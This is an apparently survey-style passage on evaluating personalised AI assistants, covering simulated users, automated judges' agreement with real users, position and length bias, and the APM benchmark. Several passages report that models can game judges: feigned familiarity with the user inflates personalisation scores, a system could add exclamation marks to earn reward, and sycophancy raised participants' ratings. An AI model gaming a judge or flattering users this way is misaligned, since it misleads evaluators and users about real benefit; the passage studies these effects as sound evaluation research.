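Hong and colleagues built USimBench from 150 real sessions to test simulators. The simulator takes over from the user partway through a session, and the researchers compare its behaviour with the user's. Retrieval brought the content of the conversation closer to the original for 11 of 12 underlying models. But on each of three measures of feedback behaviour, such as when users express approval or dissatisfaction, it improved only 3 of the 10 models with complete results. When a simulator is used to compare responses, matching the user's feedback matters more than matching their wording,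 because a simulator that writes like the user may still rate responses differently.

Simulators can also give ratings that hardly depend on the conversation. One model, using a generic five-point scale, kept all four of its ratings unchanged in 82% of multi-turn sessions. Other models received a description of the behaviour each point represents and had to find evidence before rating. They kept their ratings unchanged in at most 5.7% of sessions, though the models differed as well as the instructions.

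Some simulators build personas from real conversations. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) tests one called RealUserSim, which extracts a user's demographics, habits and example messages. To imitate a particular user, it infers the persona from the same conversation it is later compared with, so the researchers leave out the example messages to avoid revealing the user's replies. Even a summary of that conversation could reveal how the user reacted. Building the persona only from earlier conversations would be a stricter test, and closer to what a deployed assistant has to do.

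### Where simulated users are still useful

Simulated users are useful for finding faults before real people encounter them. A developer can run thousands of simulated conversations to check whether an assistant forgets a stated preference, mentions private details unnecessarily or keeps addressing a nurse as a beginner. These are faults whether the user is simulated or real. A test that finds no faults is less informative, because real users write shorter messages and raise topics that simulated users avoid.

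Researchers can also use simulated users to test whether a model follows a written preference. Circularity is not a problem here, because the claim is only about the text. For example, Kleine Buening and colleagues reversed a simulated user's preferences after 250 interactions, from concise and casual to detailed and professional, and found that the model quickly adapted. This test would be difficult to run with real people, because they can't change their preferences on request.

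Simulation can help researchers choose which systems to test on people, provided the differences between the systems are large. In the experiment by Kirk and colleagues, simulation would have correctly identified the profile-in-prompt model as the weakest, but would have been a poor way to choose between the individually trained and pooled models. Before relying on simulation even for screening, researchers should run a small trial of the same systems with real users and check that the simulation gets the large differences right.

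Researchers still need a person's own verdict to claim that a response suits that person. This matters especially in conversations about emotional wellbeing, where real participants differed most from one another but simulated users remained very similar.

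## Testing whether an automated judge agrees with users

An automated judge is worth using only if it picks the responses that users would pick. To test this, researchers collect users' real choices between pairs of responses, show the judge the same pairs and count how often it agrees. They also ask other people to predict the users' choices, which shows how hard the task is. Finally, they test the judge with each user's real profile and with a scrambled one. A judge can often agree with users just by picking responses that nearly everyone likes, so the real profile should improve its agreement more than the scrambled one does.

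A judge's mistakes can also favour one side. Let w be the true win rate of the adapted responses. Suppose the judge agrees with a proportion s of the users who prefer the adapted response and a proportion t of those who prefer the baseline. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the judge's verdicts will then give a win rate of

ws + (1 − w)(1 − t)

Suppose half of users prefer the adapted response and half prefer the baseline. The judge agrees with 90% of the first group but only 60% of the second, so it picks the adapted response for 65% of users (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4). It agrees with 75% of users, but its verdicts make an adaptation with no overall benefit look like a clear success.

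Researchers who know s and t can solve for w, but they usually have to estimate both from a small sample of human verdicts. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) tested such corrections on comparisons that all had human verdicts, using 10% of those verdicts for the estimates. The uncorrected win rates were biased, and solving for w gave a margin of error too wide to be useful. Other ways of combining the judge's and human verdicts gave narrower margins that included the true win rate.

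### Judging each pair in both orders

Many judges favour whichever response comes first, or whichever comes last. Hong and colleagues therefore had their judge compare each pair twice, once in each order. Let p_ab be the probability the judge gives to the first response being better when A comes first, and p_ba the same probability when B comes first. The combined preference for A is

(p_ab + 1 − p_ba) / 2

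Suppose A is the adapted explanation of lisinopril and B is the baseline. With A first, the judge gives A a probability of 0.70. With B first, it gives each a probability of 0.50. A's average is 0.60. Using only one order would have shown either a strong preference for A or a tie.

*The Format is the Filter* (2026) explains why averaging the two orders works. Swapping the responses changes which one benefits from the judge's position bias, but not the judge's underlying preference between them. If that preference for A is q and the judge adds b to whichever response comes first, A gets q + b in one order and q − b in the other, so the average is q. In the example, q is 0.60 and b is 0.10. The calculation is less exact near the ends of the scale, since a judge that already gives A 0.98 can't add 0.10.

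In a pilot study, Hong and colleagues found an average position bias of only 0.028, but reversing the order of the responses changed the verdict in 9.3% of comparisons. Verdicts that change with the order seem little better than guesses. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) tested four judges on pairs with a known correct verdict. The judges were right on 60% to 69% of the pairs where they gave the same verdict in both orders, and on 47% to 51% of the rest.

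Averaging a judge's results over both orders of presentation treats the two responses fairly, but it doesn't make a poor judge good. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared the accuracy of 18 judges using one order with their accuracy using the average of both. Only Gemini 3 Flash became significantly more accurate with averaging, by 6.1 points on one set of pairs.

### Predicting a choice from a persona

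Earlier researchers had found that automated judges agreed with people more than 80% of the time in general comparisons of responses. In *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, Dong, Hu and Collier (2024) tested whether this held for personalisation. They gave four models a description of a real person and two answers, asked which the person would prefer, and checked the prediction against data from that person. GPT-4 had the highest average accuracy, at 72.5%, but its accuracy varied greatly between tasks.

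| Source of the choices | GPT-4's agreement (chance is 50%) |
|---|---|
| Reddit posts containing clues to the writer's age, location and so on | 94.6% |
| PRISM, the ratings of responses that Kirk and colleagues collected in 2023 | 72.8% |
| American opinion surveys | 63.5% |
| Reactions to upsetting news articles | 59.1% |

The Reddit task was easy because one of the two answers plainly matched the persona. If a persona lists outdoor activities as an interest, a judge can choose "I love hiking" over "I prefer watching movies indoors" without any insight into the person.

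Dong and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement elsewhere to personas that lack the relevant information. Knowing that somebody is a doctor, for example, is little help in predicting what they like to drink. They therefore asked the judges to rate their certainty from 1 to 100, and looked separately at verdicts rated above 80. On the opinion surveys, GPT-4 was right in 80.4% of the verdicts it was certain about and 60.2% of the others. On PRISM the figures were 90.8% and 70.3%.

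This improvement applied to only a small share of verdicts, since GPT-4 gave high-certainty verdicts on just 480 of 3,015 survey questions and 120 of 991 PRISM pairs. On the surveys, GPT-3.5's high-certainty verdicts were right slightly less often than its other verdicts. Letting the judges declare a tie didn't solve the problem either, because they rarely did so.

Dong and colleagues also ran GPT-4 with personas that included little besides the person's religion. On the opinion surveys, its agreement fell from about 63% to 59%. On PRISM it stayed at about 73%, so the rest of the persona apparently contributed nothing. They suggest that one PRISM response was often so much better than the other that the persona hardly mattered.

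This makes it risky to filter tests of personalisation by the judge's certainty. With only religion in the persona, GPT-4 was still certain about 92 PRISM pairs and right about 88% of them, presumably because most people would have made the same choice. If researchers keep only the certain verdicts, they may discard the pairs on which tastes differ, which are the ones that can show a matching gain.

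### How well other people do

The 62% agreement is close to what people achieved on the same task. Dong and colleagues asked crowd workers to predict answers to 300 of the survey questions from the same personas. The majority vote of three workers was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 62.3% for GPT-4. The personas themselves were probably a large part of the reason agreement was low, although a better model might have found something that both the workers and GPT-4 missed.

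*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a formal procedure for deciding whether a model can replace human annotators. *AltRA-Test* (2026) extends it to projects in which different people label different items. The extended test repeatedly draws small panels of human annotators, replaces one member with the automated judge, and checks whether agreement within the panel falls by more than a set margin. It often needs only about 100 items.

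Some researchers report a judge's agreement with people as a share of people's agreement with each other. In *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026), GPT-5.4 reached a kappa of 0.48 with the majority of human annotators, about two-thirds of the experts' average of 0.724 with one another. This comparison is fairer than expecting perfect agreement. But where people barely agree with each other, a judge can match their level of agreement and still be unreliable.

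All these methods test whether a judge can replace an annotator, but the annotator may not know what the user wants. *EMPA* (2026) describes a pilot study in which annotators rated responses while playing unfamiliar personas, such as an elite climber or someone with a rare disease. The annotators disagreed a good deal and tended to rely on stereotypes.

### When high agreement is easy to get

Two recent papers report much higher agreement than Dong and colleagues did. In *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026), a judge agreed with the majority verdict of computer science graduate students in 90.1% of cases. The judge and the students read the same profiles, so the result shows that they interpreted them similarly, but the users described in the profiles did not take part in the evaluation.

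*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports 97.5% agreement between human annotators and a judge that had a list of what each user wanted from an answer. In each pair, one response was written to follow the list and the other to avoid it. Annotators gave the two kinds of response average scores of about 4.9 and 1.5 out of 5 for meeting the user's requirements, so anyone with the list could have told them apart.

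Judges without the list did much worse. The best model Ma and colleagues tested was right on at most 75.9% of pairs in any subject area. It had no profile either, so it must have relied on general quality, and annotators did find the rejected responses somewhat less helpful. Adding users' past questions to the prompt made the judges less accurate on average. When a separate model first turned those questions into a list of what the user probably wanted, accuracy recovered and often exceeded the original level.

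The pairs used for validation should therefore be as hard as those the judge will face. On the PRISM data, *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) found that participants' ratings of the responses they chose and rejected differed by about 28 points, while a judge's scores differed by about 5. The pairs in the MyScholarQA study were even harder, and Balepur and colleagues found that judges did no better than always guessing the more common verdict.

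### Planting mistakes for the judge to find

Researchers can also write responses with known faults and check whether a judge detects the faults. Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues (2026) did this in *PersEvalBench* with 403 artificial conversation histories. In one, a user insists on online-only options and later switches to a hybrid arrangement. A response that still follows the old requirement uses a real but outdated detail from the history.

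Each history came with a correct response and one containing a single deliberate mistake. The judge had to classify each response as using the history properly, failing to use something relevant, or using something it should have left alone. On 100 of the histories, two people identified 94.4% of the failures to use relevant information, while the best judge in the published comparison identified 63.9%. Across the whole benchmark, judges often detected a problem in responses with this kind of failure but mistook it for the opposite one, classifying 26.6% of these responses as using too much.

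Two people did worse than some automated judges at spotting when a response used information it should have left out. They caught 56.3% of these cases, compared with 70.0% for Kimi K2.5. But Kimi K2.5 also flagged 26% of the correct responses, while the two people flagged 5.5% on average. The share of mistakes caught is therefore not enough to evaluate a judge, because a judge that flagged every response would get a perfect score.

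Judges picked the correct response in 89.0% of pairs when they saw both responses together. When they rated each response separately, they scored the correct one higher in only 63.0% of pairs, mostly because the scores often tied. This supports asking judges to compare responses rather than score them separately. It also means a judge may recognise the better of two adaptations without being able to tell whether either is appropriate.

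### Judges that like adaptation more than people do

Zhang and colleagues compared models with people at three stages of personalisation: working out facts about a user from past conversations, deciding which ones matter for a new question, and writing the response. They used 550 real conversations from 50 users and almost 19,000 judgements from annotators.

At the first stage, annotators found problems with an additional 22% of the facts that a model had extracted when the conversations were real rather than artificial. Just over half of the flagged facts were overgeneralisations. Another 16% confused the task with the user. For example, a model credited a user with five years of marketing experience because of a fictional cover letter. Zhang and colleagues trained a small classifier on the annotators' verdicts and used it to send doubtful facts back for revision. In a test on 250 facts,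 this raised the share that people accepted from 58% to over 90%.

At the second stage, three annotators and five models judged whether each fact should affect the answer to a particular question. The judgement was yes about 20% of the time for the annotators and 40% to 60% of the time for the models. Language Interaction Lab's *Who Is Personalization Actually For?*, a summary by the same researchers, gives the example of a computer-themed holiday recommended to someone who once mentioned being a software developer.

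The models agreed with one another more than the people did (average kappa 0.60 compared with 0.43), but agreement between models and people was only 0.30. A majority vote among several models would therefore not have fixed the low agreement with people, because the models tended to make the same mistake. Training on human verdicts helped. For example, an untrained Qwen3-4B judged that a user's creativity should affect an explanation of the difference between a mode and a scale in music, while the trained version judged that a basic definition should stay the same.

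In the final stage, Zhang and colleagues gave the models only the facts that most annotators had considered relevant. People rated 54.6% of the resulting adapted responses no better than the generic ones, even though this selection of facts should have favoured the adapted responses. The same five models then judged the responses on the same five-point scale, where 3 is neutral and higher numbers favour the adapted response.

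| Judge | Average rating | Correlation with people's average rating |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3.18 | – |
| Gemma-4-31B | 3.41 | 0.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.43 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 3.49 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.52 | 0.31 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4.02 | 0.38 |

Every judge rated adaptation more favourably than people did. Llama-3.3-70B had both the highest correlation with people's ratings and the most inflated scores, which is possible because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change a correlation. Such a judge might be useful for ranking adapted responses but poor for deciding whether any of them beats the baseline. Llama-3.3-70B is also an exception to Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that open-weight judges (those whose weights anyone can download) correlate poorly with people.

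A correlation of 0.38 is less bad than it looks. The three annotators' ratings had an average correlation of only 0.325 with one another. If a fourth person agreed with each of them to the same extent, that person's ratings would correlate with the average of the three at about

0.325 / √[(1 + 2 × 0.325) / 3] ≈ 0.44

The best judges came fairly close to the level of agreement between people, so much of the low correlation reflects disagreement among people. That disagreement cannot explain why all five judges gave higher ratings than people did. Zhang and colleagues also trained scoring models on the human ratings, but the correlation between the models' scores and people's ratings reached only about 0.3.

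### Rewarding the mention of personal details

The ratings may be inflated partly because some judges reward a response for mentioning facts about the user, even if it does nothing with them. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a response that begins "Given your interest in machine learning" but is otherwise generic. They used GPT-5.4 to find responses that mentioned a user's details, then compared each judge's average rating for these with its average for the rest.

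People's ratings of responses that mentioned details and those that didn't differed by only 0.03 points. Several open-weight judges rated responses that mentioned details clearly higher, while GPT-5.4 rated them 0.07 points lower and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated them 0.39 points lower. Claude was therefore also biased, but in the opposite direction from the open-weight judges. Spohn and colleagues found a similar weakness when a model that wrote as if it knew the user, but didn't, received higher scores for personalisation.

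Models that mentioned users' details more often when responding also tended to reward such mentions more when judging, with a correlation of 0.90. Claude mentioned details in only 5% of its responses. The correlation is only suggestive because it covers five models, but it is a good reason not to let the model that writes the adapted responses also judge them.

The human ratings came from third parties, so they show only that the judges rate adaptation more favourably than outsiders do. The judges' ratings may be closer to users' own views than they appear if users would have liked the adapted responses more than the annotators did, but they are even further off if users would have found those responses intrusive.

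### Showing the profile to the assistant, the judge or both

A judge's verdict on an adapted response may depend on whether the judge knows who the response is for. Hong and colleagues tested this in UXBench Pro by separately varying whether the assistant saw the user's profile when writing the response and whether the judge saw it when comparing responses. The profile summarised the user's feedback habits, age, type of phone, use of AI, stage of life, region and education.

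| What the judge saw | Preferred the response written without the profile | Preferred the adapted response |
|---|---|---|
| No profile | 62.5% | 37.5% |
| A scrambled profile | about 59% | about 41% |
| The user's own profile | 54.8% | 45.2% |

Giving the judge the user's own profile moved the result by 7.7 points. Replacing it with a scrambled profile removed 57% of that shift, so about 4.4 points depended on having the right profile and the other 3.3 came from having any profile. Without the scrambled version, the whole shift would have looked like evidence that the judge was using information specific to each user.

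A judge without the profile may mark down an explanation of lisinopril written for a nurse because it leaves out what the hormone does. But a judge with the profile may reward a response merely for resembling the profile, as a simulated user does when it shares a persona with the model under test. Adapted responses lost overall whether or not the judge had the profile, although they did better with some groups of users. The real users never saw these new responses, so we can't tell from the table which result is closer to their preferences.

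### Whether the profile makes the judge more accurate

Hong and colleagues built a separate test, URM-Bench, to find out whether profiles help a judge predict real choices. It uses 800 pairs of responses from the assistant's logs. For some pairs, the user had seen both responses together and chosen one. For others, the user had asked the assistant to try again, and the researchers assumed that the later response was better, which won't always be true.

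Hong and colleagues compared their own judge, trained on users' past choices, with 18 general-purpose models. Without profiles, the trained judge agreed with users on 76.9% of pairs, while the general-purpose models agreed with them on 55% to 65%. With profiles, the trained judge reached 81.9%, and 17 of the 18 general-purpose models improved. Ten contracted staff averaged 82.7% on the same task without seeing any profiles.

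Hong and colleagues also sorted the pairs into four equal groups according to what made the preferred response better.

| What the preferred response did better | Trained judge without profile | Trained judge with profile | Average change across all 19 judges | People without profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised the user's current state | 86.5% | 86.5% | −0.7 points | 87.0% |
| Worked out an underlying need | 80.5% | 80.5% | −1.9 points | 80.2% |
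| Suited the user's preferred style | 62.0% | 76.0% | +10.7 points | 80.7% |
| Respected a long-term preference | 78.5% | 84.5% | +1.7 points | 82.9% |

Profiles mainly helped the judges assess style, where all 19 improved. The profiles made almost no difference to judging whether a response had recognised the user's state or need, perhaps because the conversation already contained that information. The trained judge also became better at recognising long-term preferences, but the others gained little on average.

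Hong and colleagues suggest that profiles are most useful when the conversation doesn't reveal which response suits the user, but the human results complicate this explanation. Without a profile, the general models averaged 53.6% on style, barely better than chance, while people reached 80.7%. People must have relied on clues in the conversation or on a sense of what most users like, and the judges seem not to have used these. A profile may therefore be making up for a weakness in the judge, in which case a better judge would not need one.

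The trained judge may have done better partly because it learned from the same kind of choices it was tested on, made by users of the same assistant. Its method also mattered, since it compared the two responses directly, while another model trained on the same kind of choices scored each response separately and reached only 59.5%.

Further tests checked whether the judge used the profile's content. Accuracy with text that contained no information about the user differed by only 0.1 points from accuracy with no profile. Reversing all seven features in the profile changed accuracy by 7.3 points overall and by 17.4 points for style. Changing only the user's expertise had a large effect on style judgements, while changing only their region had essentially none. But a stricter test of whether the judge interpreted technical proficiency correctly found no significant effect, so some features may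 change the judge's decisions without being interpreted correctly.

Giving general models more time to reason did not make up for missing information. The extra time helped one of the four general models that Hong and colleagues tested, and it lowered GPT-5.5's accuracy by 5.1 points when that model had no profile.

URM-Bench has an important gap as a check on UXBench Pro's results, because its pairs came from the assistant's ordinary logs and did not compare a response written from the profile with one written without it. A judge could do well on these pairs and still score responses too highly when they echo the profile it was given.

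To check agreement directly, researchers would ask a sample of users to choose between their own adapted response and the baseline. The judge would then compare each pair in both orders with no profile, with the user's own profile and with a scrambled one. Researchers should report the judge's agreement with users separately for those who chose the adapted response and those who chose the baseline, because a judge biased towards adaptation will do well with the first group and badly with the second. They also need these two rates to correct the judge's win rate on responses that no user has seen.

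## Separating adaptation from length, warmth and other surface style

Spohn and colleagues tested how an automated judge is affected by warmth, general quality and writing as if the model knows the user. They had Qwen3.5-27B respond to 100 ordinary prompts with no special instruction, with an instruction to write as if it knew the user, and with an instruction to be warm. The model never received any information about a user. They also collected responses from a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, with no special instruction.

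The judge, gpt-oss-120b, rated each response for quality and for personalisation. It rated personalisation once without a profile, once with a randomly chosen list of traits, and once with a randomly chosen persona.

| Responses | Quality | Personalisation: no profile | Personalisation: list of traits | Personalisation: persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, no instruction | 8.06 | 1.90 | 4.87 | 0.81 |
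| Large model, told to write as if it knew the user | 6.46 | 8.89 | 5.48 | 1.78 |
| Large model, told to be warm | 7.62 | 3.92 | 5.56 | 1.10 |
| Small model, no instruction | 4.98 | 1.55 | 3.41 | 0.68 |

The scale ran from 1 to 10, so the averages below 1 mean that some scores must have fallen outside it.

When the judge had no profile, pretending to know the user raised the personalisation score by 7 points, although the judge considered these responses worse overall. The increase fell to 0.6 points when the judge had a list of traits and to 1.0 when it had a persona. Even these smaller increases were mistakes, because the model had never seen the traits or personas.

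Warmth also raised all three personalisation scores. When the judge had the list of traits, warmth raised the score slightly more than pretending to know the user did. General quality had a larger effect in that condition, where the large model scored 1.5 points higher than the small one. A profile therefore makes a judge much harder to fool with false familiarity, but the judge may still mistake a well-written response for one that suits the user.

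Developers can easily run the same control on their own judge. They tell the model to write as if it knows the user, without giving it a profile, and have the judge score the result and the adapted response. If both get equal scores, the scores are no evidence that the profile helped.

### Giving simulated users arbitrary preferences

Spohn and colleagues designed their benchmark, Arbitrary Preference Mapping (APM), so that a generally pleasing style has no advantage on average. It works as follows:

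1. Each simulated user u has a list of attributes, aᵤ. There are 10 possible attributes, including "anxious", "verbose" and "tech-savvy". An attribute has the value 1 if the user shows it, −1 if the user shows its opposite, and 0 if it doesn't apply. In the main experiments, only one attribute applies to each user.
2. A language model rewrites ordinary prompts in the user's style. These prompts form the user's history, but they never mention what kind of response the user likes.
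3. The researchers choose 10 response principles, such as "gentle", "elaborate" and "persuasive".
4. They draw a random table of numbers, C, that links attributes to principles. The entry Cⱼᵢ determines how much attribute i makes a user want principle j. If it is negative, the user wants responses that avoid the principle. C is the same for all users in a run, and the system under test never sees it.
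5. The user's preferences are pᵤ = C aᵤ. A judge scores how strongly response y follows each principle, Jⱼ(y), and the reward is the sum over j of pᵤⱼ Jⱼ(y).

Anxious users might like gentle responses in one run and dislike them in the next, so a system can't rely on stereotypes. It has to learn the preferences from scores that 4,000 simulated training users give to sample responses, then use a new user's history to work out which preferences apply.

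The judge also rates only specific qualities, such as how elaborate a response is, and never "personalisation" as a whole. Neither end of these scales is better in itself.

### Why the judge's bias cancels out

Let y₀ be a response that ignores the user's history. Replacing pᵤ with C aᵤ gives the reward

r = Σⱼ Σᵢ Cⱼᵢ aᵤᵢ Jⱼ(y₀)

The researchers draw C independently of the user, the prompt and the response, so the expected value of each term is a product of two expected values:

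E[r] = Σⱼ Σᵢ E[Cⱼᵢ] E[aᵤᵢ Jⱼ(y₀)]

Each entry of C is equally likely to be positive or negative and averages zero, so E[r] = 0. This holds however biased the judge is, because its scores appear only in the factor multiplied by this zero average.

Suppose an anxious user may like or dislike gentle responses, and may like or dislike elaborate ones, with all four combinations equally likely. Each like has a weight of 1 and each dislike a weight of −1. A generic response scores 8 for gentleness and 6 for elaborateness. A warmer one scores 10 and 6. A fully adapted response scores 9 on each trait the user likes and 2 on each trait the user dislikes.

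| The user likes | Generic | Warmer | Adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle and elaborate responses | 8 + 6 = 14 | 10 + 6 = 16 | 9 + 9 = 18 |
| Gentle but not elaborate responses | 8 − 6 = 2 | 10 − 6 = 4 | 9 − 2 = 7 |
| Elaborate but not gentle responses | −8 + 6 = −2 | −10 + 6 = −4 | −2 + 9 = 7 |
| Neither | −8 − 6 = −14 | −10 − 6 = −16 | −2 − 2 = −4 |
| Average reward | 0 | 0 | 7 |

Extra warmth raises scores from users who like gentleness as much as it lowers scores from users who don't. The adapted response does better because its style changes with the user's preferences.

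Spohn and colleagues also prove that if a user's preferences are as likely as their exact opposites, one generic response should beat another 50% of the time, counting ties as half a win.

The cancellation holds only on average over many draws of C. Spohn and colleagues used 10 draws, and the generic Qwen responses had a win-to-loss ratio of 1.04, close to the expected 1. The judge's mistakes can still affect the score of a system that adapts. If the judge takes exclamation marks for enthusiasm, a system can earn rewards by adding them for users who want enthusiasm. This is a real risk because the same judge scored the systems in both training and testing.

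### How well the systems adapted

The ratio of 1.79 mentioned earlier, the best in the main comparison, came from the hybrid method with Qwen-3.5-27B. Giving the model the user's true preference raised the ratio to 2.88 and the win rate excluding ties from about 64% to 74%. Failing to identify the preference therefore lowered the win rate by about 10 percentage points.

Even with the right preference, the adapted response lost about a quarter of the comparisons that weren't ties. Spohn and colleagues point out that short factual questions leave little room for style, and that a generic response sometimes matches the user's preference by luck.

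The ratio improved with more evidence about the user, from 1.52 with one past prompt to 1.79 with two and 2.21 with four. It also depended on the number of training users, and was only 1.23 with 500. Systems that retrieved information from similar users did much worse, at about 1.17 with Qwen and no better than the baseline with the smaller Llama-3.1-8B.

Style instructions can also affect a model's accuracy. The method that reached 1.79 lowered Qwen's accuracy by 4.5 points on a test of general capabilities, 10.5 points on a test of common falsehoods and 14.1 points on a test of age bias.

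The benchmark is good evidence that a system can learn a hidden style preference, but it can't show that real users benefit. Its users and their histories are artificial, and the histories contain unusually strong clues. For example, the phrase "nervous about" was over 6,000 times as common in anxious users' prompts as in other users' prompts. A real teenager who is anxious about lisinopril may just ask what the drug does, without mentioning the anxiety.

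Real preferences aren't arbitrary either. If anxious people usually prefer gentle explanations, a model that gives them gentle explanations by default will help many of them, but its APM score won't reflect this. The benchmark also assumes that all users with the same attributes have the same preferences, and that researchers can list the relevant styles in advance.

Narrow ratings can also miss qualities that people notice when they consider a response as a whole. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practising lawyers assessed legal work that a model had produced at three intended levels of quality. Their judgements matched the intended order 66.9% of the time when they compared two outputs directly, but 54.2% when they scored outputs against detailed criteria. Rating style is simpler than applying legal criteria, but it still makes sense to collect users' overall choices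 alongside narrow ratings.

### Estimating the result at equal length

Researchers can't give real users random preferences, but they can measure surface features and estimate how much each one affects people's choices. Length is the easiest to measure. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) does this simply, with a logistic regression that uses the ratio of two responses' lengths to predict which one wins. The predicted win rate for responses of equal length is the length-adjusted result.

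The same idea works with the difference in length. Let d be the number of characters, in hundreds, by which the adapted response exceeds the baseline. The model is

probability that the adapted response wins = σ(a + bd), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here a measures the adapted response's advantage at equal length, and b measures the effect of length. Suppose the data give a = 0.2 and b = 0.45. An adapted response that is 100 characters longer wins about 66% of comparisons (σ(0.65)), while one of equal length wins about 55% (σ(0.2)). Length accounts for about 11 of the longer response's 16 percentage points above an even split.

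Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, use a fuller model for an automated judge:

σ(θ + φ tanh(d/s) + ψγ)

θ is the difference between the two systems, γ is the difficulty of the question for the baseline, and s is the standard deviation of the differences in length. The tanh function levels off, so each extra paragraph matters less than the one before. Setting d to zero removes the length term, and averaging over the questions gives the adjusted win rate.

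Dubois and colleagues tested a length adjustment by telling GPT-4 Turbo to be either concise or detailed and comparing the results with its ordinary responses. Its win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% before the adjustment, but only from 41.9% to 51.6% after it. The adjustment also brought the benchmark's ranking of models closer to rankings from human votes, raising the correlation from 0.94 to 0.98.

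Adjusting scores for length can create new ways to cheat. A developer could truncate a model's responses to questions it answers badly. The regression would then attribute the losses to length, and the adjusted score would rise. Dubois and colleagues reduce this risk by penalising large estimates of the length effect.

Researchers can add other surface features, such as warmth or the use of the reader's name, to the regression in the same way. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) includes a feature of the responses and the difference in word count, then estimates how much the win rate would change if the feature changed but the lengths did not.

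A simpler alternative is to keep only pairs of nearly equal length. *reWordBench* (2025) keeps pairs that differ by at most three tokens, which leaves 100 to 250 pairs in each setting. This avoids assumptions about the shape of the length effect, but it discards a lot of data, and the remaining questions may not be typical.

### How much length explained in a real trial

Kirk and colleagues had participants choose between four responses, so their regression gives each response j a score, mⱼ + λLⱼ, where mⱼ depends on the model and Lⱼ is the response's length. The probability of picking response j is

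exp(mⱼ + λLⱼ) / Σₖ exp(mₖ + λLₖ)

The earlier figure for length, 1.57 times the odds of a first pick for each extra 100 characters, comes from a version of the analysis that also included four style traits.

First responses from the two trained models were on average 49 characters longer than those from the off-the-shelf model. At 1.57 times the odds of a pick per 100 extra characters, that difference alone would multiply the odds by 1.57^0.49, or about 1.25. The individually trained model's odds were 1.46 times the off-the-shelf model's, so accounting for length leaves a factor of roughly 1.46 / 1.25, or 1.17. The full regression gives 1.14.

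| Compared with the off-the-shelf model | Individually trained | Pooled | Profile in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of a first pick | 1.46 | 1.31 | 0.80 |
| Odds of a first pick, adjusted for length | 1.14 | 1.02 | 0.98 |
| Odds of a first-place ranking | 1.70 | 1.60 | 0.80 |
| Odds of a first-place ranking, adjusted | 1.19 | 1.19 | 1.00 |
| Rating | +5.8 | +4.3 | −3.6 |
| Rating, adjusted | +3.3 | +2.5 | −2.0 |

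Length explains most of the differences in picks and rankings. The individually trained model still had an advantage over the off-the-shelf model, but for first picks the adjusted 95% interval runs from 1.00 to 1.29, so the true advantage could be close to zero.

Kirk and colleagues take the remaining advantage as a sign that individual training does more than lengthen responses. That is plausible for first picks, where the pooled model's advantage almost disappeared. But in the final rankings, both trained models had the same adjusted odds, which suggests that the remaining advantage there was not specific to individual training.

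The adjusted rankings and ratings are harder to interpret than the first picks. Participants decided how long to talk to each model, and they may have talked longer to the ones they liked. If so, adjusting for conversation length would remove part of the advantage we want to measure. First responses avoid this problem because each model wrote its response before the participant could react.

### When length is part of the benefit

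Adjusting for length, like matching responses for length, can remove part of the benefit of adaptation. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) divides response quality into desirability (such as trustworthiness), which doesn't depend on length, and the amount of information, which does. The adjusted result still helps show whether a developer could get the same benefit more easily by making every response longer.

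Differences between users can help to show whether an advantage due to length is a benefit of adaptation. Suppose the adapted responses are 100 characters longer than the baseline for half of the users and 100 characters shorter for the other half, and they win 70% of comparisons in both groups. A regression would find no overall effect of length, so the adjusted win rate would stay at 70%. The whole advantage might still come from length, because beginners got more detail and experts got less. This would be a real benefit of adaptation, since making every response longer would not produce it.

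If the adapted responses are 100 characters longer than the baseline for every user, the regression can't separate the effect of length on people's preferences from the effect of other differences. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) warns that length-adjusted win rates can be inaccurate when one model's responses are always longer than the baseline's, and suggests prompting models to write some shorter or longer responses. For personalisation, researchers could generate a short and a long version of both the adapted response and the baseline, then compare all four to see whether the profile helps at each length.

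A single length effect for everyone can also be wrong for particular users. If most people prefer longer responses, the regression will treat a short response as disadvantaged, even when it goes to a nurse who wanted a short one. With enough data, researchers can estimate the effect separately for groups they defined in advance, such as beginners and experts.

### Flattery, friendliness and useful detail

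Other traits are harder to classify as style or substance. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-5.4 score the models' side of each conversation from 1 to 10 on four traits:

- *Specificity* is concrete detail that fits the user's situation.
- *Sycophancy* is excessive agreement and unwarranted flattery.
- *Relationship-seeking* means acting like a friend, for example by claiming shared experiences.
- *Opinionatedness* is a willingness to take clear positions.

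They then predicted participants' ratings from all four traits and conversation length. With the other features held constant, each extra point of specificity went with a rating 4.9 points higher on the 100-point scale. The increase was 2.3 points for sycophancy and 1.1 for relationship-seeking, while opinionatedness made no clear difference.

The two trained models scored higher than the other two on specificity, sycophancy and relationship-seeking. Multiplying each increase by that trait's effect on ratings gives a rough idea of what people were rewarding.

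| Feature | Increase in the trained models | Rating points per unit | Contribution to ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 0.46 | 4.88 | 2.2 |
| Length, in hundreds of characters | 2.97 | 0.64 | 1.9 |
| Sycophancy | 0.50 | 2.25 | 1.1 |
| Relationship-seeking | 0.63 | 1.11 | 0.7 |

The contributions add up to about 6 points, while the trained models' average lead over the other two was about 7. This is a rough calculation from correlations. Kirk and colleagues did not vary the traits experimentally, and a language model assigned the scores. The scores were consistent when GPT-5.4 repeated the scoring, but that doesn't show that people would agree with them.

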